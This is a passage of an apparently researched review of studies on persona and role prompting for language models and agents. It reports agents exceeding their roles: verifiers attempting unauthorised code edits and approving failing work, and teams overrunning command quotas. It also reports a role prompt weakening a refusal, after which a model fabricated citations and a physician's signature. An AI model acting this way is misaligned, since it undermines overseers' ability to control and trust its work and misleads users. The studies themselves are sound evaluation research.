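| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3% → 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5% → 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9% → 62.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% → 50.5% | 6.51 → 6.73 | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% → 34.4% | 6.78 → 6.73 | 0.0% → 0.0% |

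With expert personas, accuracy on MMLU fell in all five cases. Longer personas lowered it more. In one comparison, the shortest persona cut accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and the longest cut it to 66.3%. Without a persona, Mistral correctly gave 35/36 as the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. When prompted to act as a mathematician, it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one.

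Some of the damage may have little to do with knowledge. Hu and colleagues did not let the model write out its MMLU answers, but took whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability. With the persona they used for social science, a "genuinely helpful assistant" rather than an expert, Llama's accuracy on those subjects fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. The same persona left Llama at 68.0% on the miscellaneous subjects. Losing all knowledge of social science would lower accuracy only to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, so the persona probably disrupted the choice of letter in some other way. Llama also lost 4.4 points when its system prompt was empty, so part of its decline came from losing the default text.

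The other half of the claim, that personas help with manner, holds best for safety. The long safety-monitor persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a collection of attempts to get a model to break its rules, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The five-token version achieved about half of that gain. But the long version combines an identity with instructions for handling dangerous requests, such as explaining the problem and suggesting a safer alternative. The tests also consist of harmful requests, so they do not measure whether the persona made the model refuse more harmless ones.

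For writing and other open-ended answers, the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Mistral scored lower with the matching expert persona in all eight categories of MT-Bench, including writing and role-play. In the results that Hu and colleagues use to separate tasks that personas help from tasks they harm, reasoning and science improved while mathematics and humanities declined. They attribute the science gain to better formatting and the humanities loss to poorer recall of facts, but the same two explanations could have been used if the results were reversed. Each category has only ten questions, and many of the differences are no larger than the stated margins of error.

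The two R1 models are small models that learned step-by-step reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1, mostly on mathematics, code and science. Nearly any persona raised their scores for reasoning, coding and science, and an expert matched to the task did no better than a random one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra text triggered longer reasoning. The models' refusal rate stayed at zero even with a safety persona, because their training had erased the tendency to refuse that the persona was meant to strengthen.

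### Learning when to use a persona

Hu and colleagues used these findings to build PRISM, a training method that keeps the persona's influence only where it seems to help. It has five stages. The model writes questions suited to each of the twelve personas. It answers every question twice, once with the matching persona and once without. It then compares the two answers, twice, with their order swapped, and the persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times. Next comes a gate, a small classifier that reads the model's internal representation x of a new question and outputs a number R(x) between 0 and 1. Finally, an adapter, a small set of extra weights, learns to reproduce the winning answers without the persona text. In use, the rule is

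if R(x) ≥ 0.5, switch the adapter on; otherwise, use the original model

With PRISM, Qwen's overall score was 73.5 out of 100, compared with 71.8 by default and 72.2 with expert prompts. PRISM raised Mistral's score from 79.9 to 81.5, while ordinary expert prompts lowered it to 71.4. MMLU accuracy barely changed in any model. In Qwen, the gate sent about 6% of MMLU questions to the adapter, compared with roughly three quarters of the safety questions. In the two R1 models, it sent more than 97% of all questions to the original model, so there was little persona effect to measure.

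PRISM's final model runs without a persona prompt. PRISM shows that a persona can help generate good training examples if a filter removes the bad ones. The method requires access to the model's weights, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A developer using an API could apply the same idea by adding an expert persona only for kinds of request where it has already produced better results than no persona. Making that comparison would take more work than just writing "You are an expert", but it would provide most of the value.

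A persona can also help on some cases and hurt on others within a single profession. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested five medical models on triage, which means deciding whether a patient should stay at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency department (ED). The prompts differed in only one sentence, such as "You are an ED nurse", which makes this an unusually clean test of identity. Emergency personas raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points among 1,466 patients with a suspected stroke, but lowered it, typically by about 10 points, among 201 people with routine complaints.

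If the emergency-doctor persona gave the model more medical knowledge, the model should have done well in both groups. A simpler reading is that the persona makes the model more likely to answer "emergency", which is usually right for a suspected stroke and usually wrong for a sore throat. Abdullahi and colleagues similarly describe personas as a prior tendency that suits some settings. Developers cannot reliably control that tendency by adding an adjective to the persona. In the 72-billion-parameter model, a "cautious" physician chose the urgent label slightly more often than a "bold" one, as one might hope, but in two other models the bold physician chose it more often.

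### Depth against clarity

Exam questions don't test much of what people want from an expert, such as judgement about what matters and advice on what to do next. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, wrote 1,140 open-ended questions for 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question under four conditions: with no role, as a generic expert such as "an expert economist", with a detailed role prompt selected by similarity search, and with a detailed role prompt that a second model chose from the search results. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which condition produced them.

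| Condition | Accuracy | Expert depth | Clarity | Safety | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| Generic expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Role found by search | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 | 4.35 |
| Role chosen by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

Roles added depth but reduced clarity by a similar amount, so the last column shows almost no net effect. Accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly.

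Xiao and colleagues found that whether a role helped depended on what the user asked for. On 850 requests for advice, such as whether to worry about three days of chest pain, answers with a role chosen by a model scored slightly higher than answers with no role (4.40 against 4.38). On 284 requests for explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, answers with no role scored higher (4.44 against 4.32). Extra caveats and terminology add little for someone who wants a concept explained. By subject, roles raised scores in medicine and psychology and lowered them in the other four.

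The detailed role prompts encouraged professional terminology, so some of the lost clarity came from following the prompt. The generic expert prompt is a better test of identity alone. It raised depth by 0.19 and lowered clarity by 0.18, with no change in accuracy. The detailed roles also produced longer answers, which model judges tend to favour, so the depth scores may be somewhat too high.

### Eight models on real users' requests

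Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, ran the most thorough test of open-ended work so far. They searched two collections of real conversations for requests in which a user gave the model a role and then a substantial task. They rewrote each request in two versions that differed only in the role, for instance by including or omitting the words "as a data scientist". They added the same one to three exact instructions to both versions, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. Eight models then had conversations of three to five turns with a simulated user.

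A program checked the exact instructions. For everything else, the researchers had a model write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task, based on the version without the role, and applied the same checklist to both conversations. Qwen3.5-397B judged each item, and the share of items passed became a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the change when the role was present, in percentage points of the scale, so a gain of 20 in expert depth means one point out of five.

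| Model | Exact instructions followed | Expert depth | Complete, usable output | Freedom from unsupported specifics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.5 | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −27.0 | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −27.1 | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −1.0 |
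| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 |

The first column contains the most troubling results and also the most reliable, because they do not depend on a judge's taste. Giving a model a role reduced how often it followed instructions by 17 to 30 percentage points, and this happened with every model. Gemini 3 Flash met all of the added instructions on 89% of requests without a role and on 60% with one. Longer answers do not explain the drop. In an analysis of about 33,000 individual instructions, the role multiplied the odds of compliance by 0.124, or by 0.127 after adjusting for length.

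For example, a user asked for a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that would find mentions of a thirteenth month's salary in German, and forbade commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. When assigned the role of analyst, it surrounded the pattern with a professional explanation that contained four commas, and noted that the pattern itself had none. Personas reduced compliance more with instructions about the body of the answer, such as forbidden words and lengths, than with instructions about its overall format, such as adding a title.

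Hu and colleagues concluded, by contrast, that personas improve format. But they relied on a judge's overall scores, and a judge may well prefer an email with a subject line and numbered questions. Software that reads an agent's output needs the exact format specified. The reviewer prompt at the start of the report requires a file and line for each fault, so the result from Ji and colleagues matters more for that prompt.

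The persona's effect on expert depth varied by model. All four Qwen models gained 18 to 20 points, GPT-5.4 gained about eight, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing. Claude's outputs also became slightly less complete. Without the persona, Claude scored about the same as the largest Qwen model, so the difference isn't explained by Claude having less room to improve. A team that tested its persona on Qwen and then switched to Claude would have lost the gain in depth and kept a 17-point loss elsewhere.

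### How far to trust the judge

The fabrication scores need the most caution. The judge looked for concrete details, such as statistics, citations, web addresses and quotations, that nothing in the prompt or conversation supported. It didn't look anything up, so a correct statistic offered without support could count as a failure. The differences in score between answers with and without a role were small, and they disappeared in the Qwen models once Ji and colleagues adjusted for length. In direct comparisons of the two answers, however, the judge favoured the answer with the role on this criterion only 22% to 36% of the time in the six models compared. The most likely explanation is that a role makes the model write more, which gives it more chances to invent details. Unsupported details also persisted into later turns.

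The judge was one of the eight models being judged and belonged to the same family as half of them. Ji and colleagues therefore had three outside models rescore 200 pairs of answers from Qwen3.5-397B. All three rated the output as more complete with the role. They also rated it as deeper, but the gain in Claude Opus 4.8's scores was only 0.05 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.35 in the original judge's. Even 0.35 is far below the original judge's 0.96 on the full set, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Ratings of correctness were mixed, with slight improvements from Qwen and Gemini and slight declines from GPT and Claude.

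Three people also marked 100 pairs. They agreed with the judge about as often as they agreed with one another, which suggests that the model applied the checklists sensibly. Establishing whether a checklist captures expertise is harder. Abdullahi and colleagues asked three clinicians to assess answers on which their model judges had been unanimous. The clinicians agreed moderately about safety, but reported low confidence for 95.9% of their responses about reasoning quality. If clinicians can't confidently tell which medical reasoning is better, a model's judgment of it deserves little weight.

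Only the first turn is a strict paired comparison. After that, each simulated user responded to what the model had just written, so the two conversations diverged and later answers no longer addressed the same questions. The simulator also received the role description in both conditions and could have hinted at it when the model had no role, which would make the measured effect too small.

### Bias and safety

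Personas can also change how well a model serves different people and what it is willing to do. The evidence on bias comes mostly from models that are long out of date, so it is a reason to test a current system but doesn't show how large the problem is now. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that gender-neutral roles answered slightly more accurately than gendered ones, and masculine roles slightly more accurately than feminine ones. They also cited work from the same year by Gupta and colleagues, who found that assigned personas brought out biases in a model's reasoning. On safety, a persona can make a model refuse more or less. The safety monitor made models refuse more, but in one of Ji and colleagues' cases, a model that declined to write a detailed medical case study without a role agreed to write it as a "Medical Researcher". Over the conversation, it supplied unsupported citations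 and a signature from a named chief of department. Any role that implies professional authority may weaken a refusal in this way, so a developer should test refusals again after adding one.

### Why expert-looking answers need not be more accurate

On a multiple-choice question, a model that knows the answer will usually choose it whatever persona it is given, and a persona cannot supply a fact the model lacks. An open-ended question requires more choices, such as how long the answer should be, which complications to mention and how specific to be. A persona can change all of these without adding to what the model knows.

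Suppose that 90% of the specific statements a model makes about heart failure are correct, whatever the prompt. A plain answer with ten statements contains nine that are right and one that is wrong. If a cardiologist persona lengthens the answer to twenty statements, eighteen are right and two are wrong. A judge with a checklist of expert points will find more of them in the longer answer and score it higher for depth, even though it is no more accurate and contains twice as many mistakes.

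When Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length, the gain in depth across the Qwen models shrank from 0.97 to 0.36 points, so the role also changed what the models included, not just how much they wrote. In one case, a user asked for a framework and code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a standard prediction method. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", the model dealt with the shortage of positive cases in such data and warned that giving fluids aggressively can endanger patients with brain injuries. The model had the same knowledge both times but used more of it when given the role.

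None of these studies compared the role with a plain request for the same qualities, such as "explain your choice of method and cover the main risks", which would be the fair control for open-ended work. If the plain request produced as much depth, the role would be a convenient abbreviation, as White and colleagues suggested. If the model also still followed the word limit and the ban on commas when given the plain request, there would be little reason to use the role.

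## Tests in tool-using agents: long role profiles and roles set by prompt alone

A persona uses more tokens in an agent than in a chat. The harness resends the system prompt at every step, so a profile of several thousand words uses up part of the token budget each time. An agent that steps outside its role can also change files, whereas a chat model would only produce an odd answer. Tests of agents therefore have to measure token use and actions as well as accuracy.

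### Five system prompts for the same questions

Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested a public collection of 503 AGENTS.md files, each covering one profession, from acoustics physicist to wetland scientist. The median file has 2,549 words, about 4,800 tokens. Each file opens with an identity sentence such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician", and nearly all follow a ten-section template that covers framing problems, choosing tools and databases, troubleshooting, reporting and knowing when the work is finished. Only the identity sentence is a persona in the narrow sense, and most of the rest is procedure and technical information. Kassis works for K-Dense, the organisation that created the profiles, so his negative results go against his employer's interest.

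He tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 4,531 science questions from nine benchmarks, using five system prompts and no tools. Fixed rules scored the answers, so no judge could reward an expert tone. The first column of figures below gives the average across the nine benchmarks, weighted equally. The other two columns cover SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Many calls to the model failed on that set for technical reasons and had to be retried.

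| System prompt | Average accuracy after retries | SuperGPQA calls that failed at first | SuperGPQA questions answered correctly without retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 72.7% | 27.9% | 54.0% |
| The profile's identity sentence alone | 72.5% | 14.3% | 63.7% |
| Generic guide to scientific rigour | 73.0% | 1.2% | 72.2% |
| Full profile of an unrelated profession | 72.4% | 0.7% | 71.9% |
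| Full profile of the matching profession | 72.1% | 1.2% | 71.6% |

The third and fourth prompts make this a better test than simply comparing results with and without the profile. The generic guide has the same ten headings and plenty of advice on controls and uncertainty, but no vocabulary from any particular field. The unrelated profile uses the same template as the matching one and is almost the same length. For a topologist's questions, for instance, the agent was given the profile of a flavour and fragrance chemist. If the matching profile had beaten only the one-line baseline, its length or general advice could have been the reason. Beating the other two prompts as well would have been evidence that the professional content helped. The unrelated profile is an imperfect control because some "unrelated" professions share ideas with the right one, as when haematology questions were paired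 with the profile of a regenerative-medicine scientist.

On average, the matching profile did not beat any of the four other prompts. Its accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower than the baseline's, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.5 to +0.2. It was also 0.9 points lower than the generic guide's, 0.5 lower than the identity sentence's and 0.3 lower than the wrong-profession prompt's. Kassis compared the matching profile with each other prompt on each benchmark and found that none of the 36 differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The identity sentence alone also made almost no difference, as with the short expert personas in earlier tests.

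With the full profile, the model produced 1.5 to 2.3 times as many output tokens as the baseline, and each successful call cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. The generic guide and the wrong profession raised costs by similar amounts, so the increase came from having a long prompt of this kind and had little to do with the profession. On 280 questions that Kassis ran three times, the profile roughly doubled the median amount of reasoning, from about 600 tokens to about 1,300, while accuracy rose by 0.7 points, which is too uncertain to count as a clear gain.

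Without retries for failed calls, the matching profile raised correct answers on SuperGPQA from 54.0% to 71.6%, and a profile for the wrong profession produced the same increase. Scores rose because the provider's service dropped far fewer of the long prompts, for reasons Kassis could not establish. A team that tried only the matching profile might well have credited the gain to expertise.

### Long profiles under a token limit

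Kassis then gave the model tools. In BioMysteryBench, an agent analyses an anonymised biological dataset, such as sequencing data, to answer a difficult question. He ran 60 problems three times with the bioinformatician's profile and three times with the one-line baseline. Agents solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% with the baseline. The difference was −10.0 points, with an interval from −16.7 to −3.3, but it varied across the three runs, at −11.7, −18.3 and zero.

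Each attempt had to finish within 35 minutes and 600,000 tokens. The token limit counted everything the model read or wrote on every turn, including the repeated system prompt. In the first run, agents in both groups took about 21 turns on average, but those with the profile used 346,000 tokens and those without it used 258,000. Sending a profile of median length 21 times takes about 100,000 tokens, a sixth of the limit, which could account for the entire difference.

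Over the three runs, agents with the profile hit one of the limits in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 without it. Most of the extra stops came from the token limit. Time stops also rose, from 17 to 25, and repeated text explains that rise less easily. Among the attempts that stayed within both limits, agents with the profile solved 84 of 92 (91%) and the others solved 102 of 119 (86%). The profile therefore did not obviously make the analysis worse, but it may not have improved it either. The attempts that hit a limit were probably on longer and harder problems, and the comparison leaves out more of these attempts for agents with the profile.

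Developers who pay for tokens also have limited budgets, so the loss matters to them even if the reasoning was just as good. It might shrink or disappear with a more generous limit. We can also learn less about identity from this experiment than from the question tests, because it included neither the identity sentence alone nor a wrong profession. Agents given the generic guide, which was tested in only one run, solved 55.0% of the problems, against 48.3% with the profile and 60.0% at baseline. The gap between the guide and the profile is four problems, which is too small to interpret. Some agents may also have had access to software that earlier agents had installed, because Kassis's cloud provider reused its containers.

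All these results come from a single model and harness, and the agent test used a single profile. This is a serious limit because Ji and colleagues found large gains in expert depth on Qwen models and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kassis also did not score open-ended work such as designing a study, where a checklist of professional standards can help more than it can on a multiple-choice question.

### Instruction files and focused skills

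Most AGENTS.md files hold facts about a software project that a model cannot know in advance, but their effect is uncertain. Kassis cites *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026), which found higher costs and no general gain in coding success. He contrasts this with Lulla and colleagues (2026), who found similar completion rates but lower median running time and fewer output tokens. Both results could be right, because a file adds text to every turn but may also save the agent from searching for the right test command, and the balance could differ between projects.

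The evidence is more favourable for skills, which are written procedures for particular kinds of task. Kassis reports that *SkillsBench* (2026), by Li, Liu and colleagues, found that carefully chosen skills raised pass rates. A profession profile is much broader. The bioinformatician's profile covers single-cell sequencing, methylation arrays, proteomics and metagenomics, and any one problem needs only a fraction of that advice.

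These studies used different models and tasks, so they don't prove that narrowness makes the difference. They do suggest that a sensible default is to write down the procedure for each job and load it when that job comes up. Kassis proposes testing a middle course, in which the agent retrieves only the relevant sections of a profile. None of the comparisons he describes tested whether a skill works better when it begins with "You are an experienced bioinformatician".

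### Prompt-only and enforced roles

A profile mostly affects how one agent works. In a team, role prompts also divide the work, and then it matters whether agents keep to the division. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, built a benchmark of 851 task templates to examine this, mostly software bugs taken from open-source projects. Each team has three roles:

- The Planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit files or run commands.
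- The Executor edits files and runs commands but sees only a short brief, so it depends on the Planner for the details.
- The Verifier reads the requirements, the Executor's work and its test logs, and then approves or rejects the result. It cannot edit the work or run tests itself.

In the enforced version, each agent runs in a separate container that holds only the files and tools its role allows. In the prompt-only version, the agents share tools and message history, and only their instructions separate their roles. The Verifier's prompt includes the sentence "You CANNOT execute commands or modify the workspace." The prompt calls for independent checking but, unlike some reviewer prompts, doesn't instruct the Verifier to oppose its teammates.

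The researchers planned 450 runs, covering 25 tasks with two variants each, three model families and three conditions. After exclusions, 400 valid runs remained, including 102 from the third condition, which enforced permissions but kept the message history shared. That condition lost many runs to a quota problem at one provider, and *TeamBench* treats it as inconclusive. The other two conditions compare as follows.

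| Measure | Prompt-only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 150 | 148 |
| Runs that passed | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| Verifier attempts to edit code | 256 | 72 |
| Occasions when the Executor did planning | 261 | 416 |
| Average share of turns that broke a role | 6.4% | 6.2% |

The difference in pass rates was not significant. Each rate has a margin of error of about eight points, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but there is no evidence in it that enforcement makes teams much more or much less successful.

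The agents' behaviour changed more. When only a prompt restrained it, the Verifier tried to edit the code about 1.7 times per run. When the harness enforced the role, the Verifier still tried about once every two runs, but the harness refused the edits. The fall from 256 attempts to 72 is therefore partly a change in behaviour, but the harness's refusals are what protect the code. An agent that both rewrites the code and approves it is no longer an independent check, and a developer who looked only at pass rates would not notice.

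With enforcement, the Verifier edited less but the Executor planned more, so the overall rate of role violations barely changed. The Executor probably planned more because it lacked the full requirements and had to work out for itself whatever the Planner's messages left unclear. Planning out of turn is usually harmless, unlike unauthorised edits, so a developer should not treat the two changes as cancelling out.

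Enforcing permissions also separated the agents' message histories, which complicates the comparison because the data were lost for the condition meant to isolate that change. Both versions used role prompts, so the experiment measures the effect of adding permissions to a role prompt but not the effect of the role prompt itself.

An experiment with a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, supports the case for enforcement. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, set a shared limit of 20 command runs for each team on a TeamBench task. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five trials, using 57 to 72 runs. When Heng showed the agents a live count, median use fell from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still went over. When the harness refused the 21st command, no team went over, and average progress on the task did not fall. Fixed quotas of 14 runs for the Executor and 6 for the Verifier also worked.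 Each condition had only five trials, but the difference between four or five violations and none is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Verifiers that approve failing work

*TeamBench* tested the Verifier's accuracy in a larger set of 2,025 runs, which tried every assignment of three small commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini) to the three roles. In 1,083 of those runs, the Verifier's verdict could be compared with an automatic grader's. The grader failed 778 of these submissions, but the Verifiers approved 384 of them (49.4%). The Verifiers rejected only 6.6% of the submissions that the grader passed.

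The other 942 runs had no valid verdict, because of timeouts, errors in the harness or Verifiers that never finished. If every missing verdict counts as the rejection of a failing submission, the share of bad work approved becomes

384 / (778 + 942) = 22.3%

The first figure shows how far to trust an approval process once it has returned a verdict. The second is closer to how often bad work gets through a system that blocks anything without explicit approval. The second calculation is generous because it counts 942 rejections the Verifier never made.

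GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36% of failing work, Haiku 4.5 60% and Gemini 3 Flash 77%. Haiku often approved without looking at the Executor's evidence, while Gemini tended to repeat the Executor's claim that the job was done. Stronger models have since appeared, so these rates are weak evidence about today's best systems. People made the same mistake in a small pilot where they filled all three roles. The human Verifiers approved all 11 submissions, none of which passed every check when the researchers graded them afterwards, although the grading software could not fully reproduce one of the tests.

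These error rates make it less surprising that a Verifier can do harm. *TeamBench* ran 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role and found that removing the Verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. The partial score gives credit for each check passed. On one bug report from the Django web framework, the Executor had written a patch that would have improved the score, but the Verifier asked for an additional safeguard, and the Executor broke one of the original tests while trying to add it. The Planner was somewhat more helpful, adding 2.4 points on average.

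### How the sign-off changes the Verifier's value

Heng reanalyzed TeamBench's published runs for six models on 28 tasks and reached the opposite conclusion, finding that removing the Verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each analysis measured. A partial score gives credit for unfinished work, while a pass requires every check to succeed. If a Verifier's feedback helps complete a few nearly correct submissions but damages many half-finished ones, the pass rate will rise and the average partial score will fall. The two analyses also used different tasks, and TeamBench's figure comes from Gemini 3 Flash, the model that was worst at verification.

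The scoring rule is another likely cause. The default grader fails even a correct program if it lacks a valid sign-off file, in which the Verifier records its verdict. A team without a Verifier has no agent assigned to write this file, and single agents are supposed to write their own but often don't. A team with a Verifier can therefore score higher just because the file was written, even if the Verifier found no faults.

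In Heng's comparison of teams with single agents, the sign-off rule accounts for most of the teams' lead. Under the default grader, teams passed 35.4% of the time and fully informed single agents 15.9%. When runs that failed only on the sign-off counted as passes, the rates were 36.0% and 31.1%, and the difference was no longer significant. Heng explicitly makes this correction only for that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the Verifier's 11 to 12 points depends on the same rule.

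TeamBench's leaderboard, which also ignores failures that concern only the sign-off, offers a partial answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 28.9% of tasks in a full team but only 1.1% in a team without a Verifier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 27.8% to 6.7%. GPT-5.4 rose from 27.8% to 34.4%. Across the 11 models other than Haiku and Sonnet, removing the Verifier raised the pass rate by only 0.6 points on average. The drops for the two Claude models look more like a fault in how they handled that condition than the loss of a good reviewer. Haiku passed 31.1% when it worked alone without even seeing the full requirements, so it evidently did not need a Verifier to solve the tasks.

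On this evidence, a Verifier defined only by a prompt is not reliably useful in itself. If a process requires a sign-off, some part of the system has to write one, but ordinary software can check for a missing file more cheaply than a second agent.

### Single agents against teams

*TeamBench* found that teams scored only 0.5 points higher than single agents on average, a difference that could easily be chance. But on the fifth of tasks where single agents did worst, teams scored 15.7 points higher, and on the next fifth they scored 8.8 points higher. On the remaining tasks they scored between 6.8 and 10.1 points lower.

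A build involving three programming languages shows how a team can help. Several file layouts were possible, and only the requirements stated which was correct. The single agent had read the requirements but spent most of its effort on the wrong part of the build, and scored 0.45 out of 1. In the team, the Planner extracted the instruction, the Executor followed it, and the Verifier rejected two faulty attempts. The team scored 1.

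The overall pattern may be weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The first is that *TeamBench* sorted the tasks by the single agent's score and then subtracted that same score to find the team's gain. If a single agent and a team are equally good but both have lucky and unlucky runs, the team will appear to gain on tasks where the single agent was unlucky and lose on tasks where it was lucky. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even if teams had no advantage on any task.

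The other reason is in the leaderboard. Five models with low solo scores gained 12 to 20 points in a team. But for four of them, a single agent without the full requirements did at least as well as the team. Sonnet 4.6, for example, passed 7.8% of tasks alone with full access, 27.8% in a team and 27.8% alone with less information. Something about the full-access condition seems to have lowered these four models' scores, and they could avoid that without a team.

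*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), led by the same first author, provides better-controlled evidence. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six benchmarks and nine models, keeping the tools, task prompts and computing budget constant. The teams differed in who communicated with whom. Members worked separately, or communicated only with a coordinator, only with one another, or with both.

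An earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), breaks the results down by task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 0.631 and a single agent 0.349, because different agents could research filings and news at the same time. In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The game often requires a few steps in a fixed order. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though both were immediately available, and used up its budget on messages.

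Across all six benchmarks, the best predictor of a team's value was how well a single agent already did. In the fitted model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × s

where s is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at s = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, more agents are likely to make matters worse. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of further tests on software and command-line tasks, and Kim and colleagues present it as a practical guide, not as a universal law.

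The 94% figure warrants caution. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that it stands for 15 of 16 cases with only 20 tasks each, and that in each case the rule had to predict the result of the best of four teams. A developer normally has to choose one design before knowing which is best. The statistical term behind the threshold also loses significance under a stricter test that allows for related results.

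Yang and Shi applied the 45% rule to customer service, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and follows a company's written policy. Their team had a coordinator, a database agent and a policy adviser. In 13 combinations of model and subject that met their basic quality checks, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 and tied in one. It lost by 13 and 22 points in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The adviser did not measurably reduce improper changes to the database, though that was the main argument for having one. A better-built team might have lost by less, because the coordinator never saw the descriptions of the tools it was giving orders about, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the change orders exactly as written.

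None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a job title. Kim and colleagues varied lines of communication, and Yang and Shi's role prompts described only the workflow. The comparisons show that any advantage for a role-playing team can come from parallel work or from how a task divides information among agents. Heng separated the effects of roles and information most cleanly. He gave gpt-6-sol 40 tasks in which the last entry of a log was hidden, which left three equally plausible answers. With a planner and a verifier, the model solved 13, about as many as it would by guessing. When he added one sentence stating the missing fact, it solved all 40.

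## Experiments with adversarial reviewers and critics

TeamBench's Verifiers approved about half of the failing work they judged, but their prompts asked only for a check. Many developers instead tell a reviewer to attack the work. They reason that models tend to approve whatever they read, and that a model reviewing its own work is likely to repeat the mistake behind the fault. Telling the reviewer to assume that the code is broken might counter both problems. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) take a similar attitude towards whole systems in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They argue that code-writing models cannot be presumed trustworthy, so their output always needs checking.

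### Do models approve too much?

Some model reviewers accept work they should reject. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid outputs but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic verifiers, also finds that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting. One exception it cites is a specialised mathematics model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

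In hardware design, by contrast, model reviewers more often reject correct work than accept faulty work. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware modules. Each pair had one correct and one faulty module with the same specification, and the reviewer saw one module at a time. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. The share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%, with GPT-4.1 rejecting the most. Some of these rejections were based on requirements that the reviewer had invented, such as a rule about coding style. GPT-4.1 already rejects too many correct modules, so a prompt that makes it more suspicious is a poor choice for this task.

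The difference may come from the task. A reviewer can check a short module against a full specification, but TeamBench's Verifiers often had to judge a teammate's claim that the work was done. Whatever the cause, a team should find out whether its reviewer is too lenient or too strict before telling it to be harsher.

Agents that review their own work can make it worse, as well as miss faults. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), agents inspected and repaired their finished patches using the review commands built into Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This improved one of the study's scores but lowered the share of tasks resolved for all three models. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell by 14.62 percentage points.

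### Four ingredients of an adversarial review

A developer who adds an "adversarial reviewer" often changes four things at once. The prompt's wording becomes hostile, the reviewer starts with a fresh context, it may run on a different model, and it may have to support its objections with evidence. The reviewer in the running example has at least three of these features, since it presumes faults, runs as a subagent with its own context, and must give a way to reproduce each fault.

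Comparisons of reviewers need two measures. Recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real faults. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Reviewing work in a fresh context helps less than its popularity suggests. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text. Reviews in a fresh session reached an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session did significantly worse, at 21.7%. These results support using a new session for a second review, but they don't show that a fresh-session review is better than a single review in the original session.

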